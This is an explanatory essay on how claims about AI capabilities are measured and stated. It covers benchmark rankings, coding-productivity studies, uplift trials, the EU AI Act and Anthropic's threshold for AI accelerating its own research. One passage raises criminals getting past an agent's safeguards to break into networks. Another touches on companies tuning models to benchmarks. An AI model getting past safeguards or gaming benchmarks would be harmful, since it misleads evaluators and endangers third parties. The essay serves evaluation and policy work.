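A benchmark can also be more reliable for ranking models than for giving them exact scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-labelling benchmark, with new pictures. Models did 11–14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Software buyers can't assume rankings will always be this stable. In METR's sample, GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality.

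The network is more useful to a researcher who wants to measure something as vague as reasoning, because Kane's approach does little to define the ability. Kane accepted that conclusions about such abilities usually need a network to support them. A buyer gets more use from Kane's explicit argument, because it ends in a decision and shows which step needs more evidence.

### More code than finished software

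Code that maintainers would accept may still never reach a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. They used a matched event study, which compared how developers' output changed around the time they adopted an AI tool with the change among similar developers who did not adopt one.

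Coding activity, measured in commits (saved changes to a project's code), rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work interactively with a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (versions made available to users). Quartz (2026) gives a lower figure for releases, reporting that the newest tools produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise.

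They attribute the shrinking gains to work that still depends on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of 0 would mean that software needs the two in fixed proportions, while a very high one would mean that either could replace the other. If both inputs have equal weight, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3),

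where A is the input from AI and H is the input from people. Both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H doesn't change, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise it by only 26%. But if people's capacity also grew by 30%, output would rise by 59%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows why a company with plenty of AI-written code might gain more from extra testers than from a faster coding agent.

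In an earlier paper, *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

Code review is one of the human limits. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that was trying to raise its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the tenth month, output per developer had nearly doubled.

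Some of that growth might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output grows by a factor of 1.8 while those coworkers' output grows by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.8/1.2 = 1.5.

On the real data, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. With the strictest adjustment for the calendar month, output reached 1.5 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so part of the gain may have other causes even after this adjustment. The company also gave them unlimited access, and He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

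A count of pull requests can fail as a measure of productivity in the same ways as a benchmark. Engineers who know managers are counting could split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found that the added requests were larger than before, with a greater share of new features and repairs. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gains were mostly in newer parts of the code, and older parts hardly benefited.

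The count didn't include the extra work for reviewers. Each one had to handle about twice as many requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more requests than human review did. Developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes any more often, but slower damage, such as engineers no longer understanding their own product, might not show up in a study of this length.

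### What people can do with a system

These workplace studies measure what people and AI achieve together, which can't be calculated from how well the AI does alone. Suppose a person answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, an AI system answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56% of the questions, and at least one is right on 94%. With the system's help, the person could score as high as 94% by always recognizing the right answer, or as low as 56%, worse than the 70% they would score alone, by choosing the wrong answer whenever only one was right. The consultants who did worse on a business case with GPT-4 had a similar problem.

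Uplift is the difference between how well people do a task with an AI system and how well they do it without one. Researchers measure it in randomised trials, where they assign people at random to work with or without the system. This avoids the main weakness of the workplace studies, where the people who adopted AI may have differed from those who did not.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials of an early code-completion tool, covering 4,867 developers. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%). In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers, by 19% according to He and colleagues. The best models of that time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a good test score did not guarantee a productivity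 gain.

Uplift matters for dangerous skills too. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial with 153 novices in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the others could not. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to +6. The trial is consistent with AI nearly doubling the novices' chance of success, and also with AI considerably reducing it.

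The result is even weaker evidence about what information the models could provide. By 2025 the best models were outscoring specialists on the UK AI Security Institute's written biology questions. But a novice has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and then carry out the procedure by hand, and could contaminate the sample even if the model explained the technique perfectly.

Counting only people who finish the whole sequence can also hide progress on individual steps. Suppose a sequence has five steps, and novices succeed at each one 58% of the time. About 6.6% will complete all five. If AI raised the success rate at each step to 65%, about 11.6% would finish. In a group of 77 people, roughly nine would finish instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

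An evaluator should test a model's knowledge by questioning it directly, and could test whether it can guide a procedure by giving the model's instructions to an experienced technician. The trial with novices is the right way to measure how much novices gain, but it was too small to do so precisely, and the models it tested are now out of date.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. Its main requirements include:

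- random assignment, balanced for participants' skill and experience with AI
- one main outcome, which the researchers choose and register before they collect any data
- a fixed version of the AI system, and the same interface for both groups apart from the AI
- records of who used AI, because people in the comparison group may use it secretly and people with access may ignore it
- graders who don't know which group produced the work
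- enough participants to detect an effect large enough to matter
- results that give the size of the effect and its confidence interval.

The records of use matter because having access to AI can have a different effect from using it. If AI raises the success rate of people who use it by ten percentage points, but only half of those with access use it, access raises the average success rate by five points. A company deciding whether to buy licences for all its staff needs the five-point figure, while someone deciding whether to use the tool needs the ten-point one.

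The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people per group at the 0.05 threshold and about 540 at 0.005. Few laboratories could train and supervise that many novices. It might be more practical to use a main outcome that gives credit for each completed step, since this provides more information per person. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better trials.

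*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result. The template covers the people and task, their AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison, the period, and the limits of the claim. Stated mostly in this form, the laboratory trial's result is that access to mid-2025 models changed the share of novices who completed the core sequence by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −9 to +6), compared with no access. Claims about trained biologists or newer models would need further evidence.

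## How to write a statement of what a system can do

The guidelines for randomised trials include a template for stating results, but most claims about AI systems rest on other kinds of test. Those claims need much the same information. A statement that someone else can check has seven parts:

1. the model or system tested, with its version and scaffold
2. the task, and how the evaluator chose examples of it
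3. the conditions, meaning the tools, time, money, number of attempts and any human help
4. the rule for what counts as success, and who applies it
5. the success rate and its uncertainty
6. the comparison group, such as people who did the same work
7. the range of cases to which the result should extend.

The range of cases is a prediction, while the other parts record what happened in a test. People tend to exaggerate the range most when they make vague claims. "This model can write software" states no range, so whoever makes the claim can dismiss any failure as a case it was never meant to cover.

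### Two existing forms

Two proposed forms overlap with this one. *Position* offers an Evaluation Card, a list of four decisions that evaluators should justify and report. Carro and colleagues describe the elements of an evaluation so that readers can compare one with another.

| Part of the statement | Evaluation Card | Framework of Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | No item | Name, version, architecture, any fine-tuning |
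| Task and choice of examples | Whether the tasks share a structure, such as common skills | Type of answer, number of steps, source and size of the test data |
| Conditions | Which causes of variation the evaluator held fixed or averaged over | Settings, tools, budget, prompting method |
| Success rule | What a higher score means | Criterion, metric, and who judges the output |
| Rate and uncertainty | Whether the conclusion holds under another theory of capability | Statistical analysis |
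| Comparison group | No item | Baselines |
| Range of cases | No item | No separate element |

The Evaluation Card adds a check on the reasoning behind the score. An evaluator who reports an average has to say so and, where possible, recalculate the result under a different theory of ability, such as one that treats it as a list of skills. The card also makes gaps in a test easier to see. The experiments in *Position* used fixed model settings and no long earlier conversation, so the results may not hold for an assistant in the middle of a long chat.

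Carro and colleagues go into more detail about judging. For instance, a language model that grades the answers shouldn't come from the same family as the model being tested, because models tend to favour their own output. Their framework describes what evaluators do and doesn't set requirements, so an evaluator could fill in every element without making a testable claim.

Neither form has a place to record the range of cases, although *Position* warns that people often reuse benchmark scores to support claims about safety or general ability that the tests were not designed for. If evaluators had to write down the intended range, readers would more easily notice when a score is used outside it.

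### A team that wants to stop reviewing bug fixes

Suppose an online shop's team hears that "this model can write software" and wants to let a system fix bugs without a person checking each change. The team needs to know how often the system would release a bad change. Its overall success rate matters less, because an engineer can take over any bug the system fails to fix.

In this invented example, the team runs a trial on the next 400 bug reports as they arrive, excluding bugs in the payment and login code, where a mistake would be especially harmful. The system gets one attempt at each bug, with a limit of one hour and $5. It can read the code and run the shop's tests, but it has no internet access or human help.

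On 100 of the bugs, the system gives up or produces a change that fails the tests. On the other 300, its change passes, so the shop would have adopted it automatically. The shop's own staff also wrote fixes for these 300 bugs and reviewed them in the usual way. Two engineers examine all 600 changes, mixed together, without knowing who wrote which. They count a change as bad if it leaves the fault in place or breaks something else, and record untidy code separately.

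They find six bad changes by the system, which is 2.0% of the 300, and five by the staff. The simple formula for a standard error works poorly for rare events, so the team uses Wilson's interval. For a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.02 and n = 300, it runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The team can now write its statement:

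> Between July and September 2026, version 2.1 of the repair agent attempted 400 consecutive bug reports for our shop, excluding payment and login code. For each bug, it had one attempt, one hour and $5, and it could use the code and tests but not the internet or human help. It produced 300 changes that passed our tests and returned the other 100 bugs to engineers. Two engineers who did not know who had written the changes judged six of the 300 to be bad (2.0%, 95% interval 0.9% to 4.3%), compared with five of 300 reviewed fixes by our staff. We expect similar results on ordinary bug reports for the same parts of this shop, as long as the agent and the code do not change substantially.

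The system properly fixed 294 of the 400 bugs, and most of its failures were harmless because the tests caught them. The overall success rate of 73.5% would have misled the team, because it sounds far too low for unsupervised work.

Before the trial, the team had decided to stop reviewing changes only if it could be confident that fewer than 5% of them would be bad. The result narrowly meets that standard. With eight bad changes instead of six, the interval would have reached 5.2%, and the trial would not have supported stopping review. It would have taken 23 bad changes to show that the true rate was above 5%, so with eight to 22 the team would have needed a larger trial.

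The comparison with staff is less precise. The agent's rate of bad changes was 0.3 percentage points higher than the staff's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.8 to +2.5 points. The team can claim that the agent is unlikely to be much worse than its reviewed staff, but not that it is as safe. If the agent makes 1,200 changes a year, the shop should expect about 24 bad ones, though the number could be as low as 11 or as high as 51.

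The interval also assumes that the bugs are independent. If 50 of them came from the same faulty component, the trial provided less information than 300 independent changes would have.

A later result could overturn the claim even if the average stayed the same. For example, none of the 300 changes deleted customers' data, but the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as 1%, or about one a month at this shop. The team should write down in advance which events would make it resume full review. These might include a single loss of data, or too many bad changes in a random sample that engineers continue to check each month. The team should also repeat the trial when the supplier replaces the model. The statement doesn't cover bug reports from someone trying to trick the agent, which need a separate test.

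### The same system and a question about misuse

A regulator might ask whether criminals could use the same agent to break into other companies' networks. The shop's statement is almost no help with that question, and a statement that answered it would need different choices in nearly every part.

The evaluator should test the system both as the supplier sells it and with its safeguards switched off, because a criminal might get past the safeguards or steal the model. The system should have the best available scaffold, and the budget and number of attempts that a serious attacker could have. Success would mean breaking into a target at least once.

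Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts on each of 20 test networks and succeeds in seven of the 2,000 attempts, or 0.35%. That rate would be a good reason not to use it as a security tester. But the seven successes are spread over three networks, so the regulator should read that the agent broke into 15% of the networks, with a 95% interval from 5% to 36%.

The comparison group also changes. If the regulator wants to know how much the agent adds to what criminals can already do, it needs an uplift trial. The regulator's result should also cover more than the shop's, including better scaffolds that someone might build next year.

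Claims also differ in the evidence needed to overturn them. Six bad changes didn't overturn the shop's claim, but one confirmed success would overturn a claim that the agent can't break into a well-defended network. Supporting that claim requires far more than a few failed attempts.

### The European definition of a general-purpose model

Laws also describe what AI systems can do, and a supplier whose system fits one of these descriptions can face costly duties. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates suppliers of general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the supplier brings it to market.

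This definition clearly applies to a model rather than a complete system, but it leaves most of the other parts undefined. It gives no number of tasks and no rule for deciding when two tasks are distinct, so translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. It also doesn't specify whose performance counts as competent, or how much help the model may have from tools and prompts.

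Further duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". A model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, a group that improves every few months. The Act mentions benchmarks as a way to assess these capabilities, and Carro and colleagues note that benchmarks appear in several of its key provisions. But the definition doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or under what conditions.

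To make the rule easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be just above the threshold, although the extra text would probably make little difference to what the model could do.

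A supplier can work out whether its model exceeds a limit on training computation before anyone tests the model. But the limit is a rough substitute for measuring ability, partly because it leaves out the computation that a model uses when it answers. The Act allows for this by letting a supplier argue that a model above the limit poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission place a model below the limit in the stricter class. Either decision requires someone to assess what the model can do, and so to answer the questions that the definition leaves open.

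### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

AI companies have also written thresholds for themselves. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes one Anthropic threshold as the point at which the company's AI speeds up its AI research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. Crossing this early-warning threshold is a reason for precautions but doesn't by itself mean that a catastrophe is likely.

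In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company stated in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company was less sure than before that the risk from automated research was low, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

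A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR, which saw that version, calculated from one of the company's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

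METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studied its internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November. As quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

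On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two organizations' estimates of the speed of progress were close. Whether the models had crossed the threshold depended on what "two years of progress in one" means.

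#### What counts as progress

People have used several quantities to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports what staff told METR about their own productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used Anthropic's figures on how much code its staff merge to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. METR's main public evidence is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an alternative version of that analysis, and Rodriguez reports another by the philosopher Toby Ord.

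| Quantity | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Productivity with the best internal model, according to staff who use it | about 12 times |
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| A researcher's total output, inferred from the amount of code | more than 2 times |
| Growth rate of AECI since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times |
| The same, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
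| Growth rate if a larger training run gave one model a one-off jump | 1.4 times |

The largest numbers are the least relevant. Staff gave their estimates in informal polls and interviews. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it found that a similar survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. Kwa acknowledges that more code is not the same as more research. For his estimate, he assumes that code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Researchers who produce twice as much may not double the pace of progress if their experiments have to wait for computers.

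The benchmark index is closer to what the threshold describes, but the estimate depends on how METR analyses it. Bot Mutiny reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods. METR had two explanations for why the estimate was lower, at 1.4, when the analysis included all developers' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

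Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have caused a one-time jump in ability rather than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR's conclusion rests mainly on other evidence. He may well be right, but outsiders can't assess that evidence because most of it is secret.

All the benchmark estimates also cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and nobody knows whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. If "progress" in the threshold means progress at everything AI systems do, the index isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

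#### Faster than what, and because of what

METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace. In its August statement, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the same research would go without AI. These comparisons can give different answers because some of the increase may have causes other than AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the increase, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic would then make as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, even though AI had not doubled its speed. With the same 80% share, AI would double Anthropic's speed if the overall pace were about 2.7 times the old one, which is still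 within METR's range.

The calculation ignores any help AI gave before October 2025, and counting that help would raise the figure of 1.67. But it shows that METR could be right that the pace had doubled while Anthropic was right that AI had not yet doubled it. A better definition would specify which comparison to use. The overall pace, whatever its cause, matters most to someone worried about how little time is left to check each new model, while the share due to AI matters more to someone worried that AI will keep speeding up its own development.

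#### How sure is sure enough

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for the growth of the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, the true figure is about equally likely to be above or below 2.

The definition, as Rodriguez describes it, doesn't specify what to do in that situation. On these figures, a company that acts at a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold would have acted already, while one that waits until it is 95% sure would not. Since the threshold is meant as an early warning, a low probability should be enough. Brinsa notes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

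The date also matters. The Risk Report covered models up to July, while METR's main estimate was for October and included three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that, using only the released models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. The public could not have detected the full acceleration from released products alone.

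#### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger. That concern is reasonable, but a company also has an interest in what the public learns about its threshold. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, so its judgement is more credible than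 the company's own. Readers still have to take much of that judgement on trust, especially the 80% share due to AI.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since changed its position and now says, in the latest filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, which could show how the company reached this conclusion.

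A version of the threshold that two evaluators could apply the same way might read: "We will treat the threshold as crossed when there is at least a 10% chance that our best internal models have improved on AECI, over the past six months, at twice their average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whatever the cause." Critics could dispute any of these choices before the result was known, since 10% may be too cautious and AECI may be the wrong measure. The company would also have less room to interpret the threshold afterwards.

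### Too long for the public, too narrow for policy

Few people outside the field will read a full paragraph about a bug-fixing agent. *Position* considers a related objection, that average scores are popular because they are easy to calculate and communicate. It replies that simple scores are legitimate, but that people who use them should state the assumptions they are making about what the scores mean.

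The public can have a short version as long as it claims no more than the full statement. The online shop could say, "Our repair agent fixes about three in four routine bugs, and about one in 50 of the changes it makes is bad." That is longer than "AI can now maintain our software" but still short, and readers can look up what "routine" means in the full statement.

Lawmakers may object that such statements are too narrow. Their rules must cover thousands of products, including some that don't exist yet, so they can't describe a separate trial for each. A broad term such as "general-purpose", or a threshold for training computation, lets them decide quickly whom a law applies to.

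That is a good reason to use broad terms when deciding who has to carry out tests, but a weaker one when deciding what follows from the results. Anthropic's threshold was short and easy to remember, but it left open what counted as progress, what to compare it with and how much certainty to require. The company could therefore make those choices itself when it reported on its own models. A legislator who doesn't want to write such details into a law can have a regulator set and update them, so that the company under test doesn't choose them.

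Narrow statements, however well worded, cover only abilities that somebody thought to test, so they may miss a dangerous new skill. A law that relies on them therefore also needs a general duty to report serious incidents and unexpected abilities.
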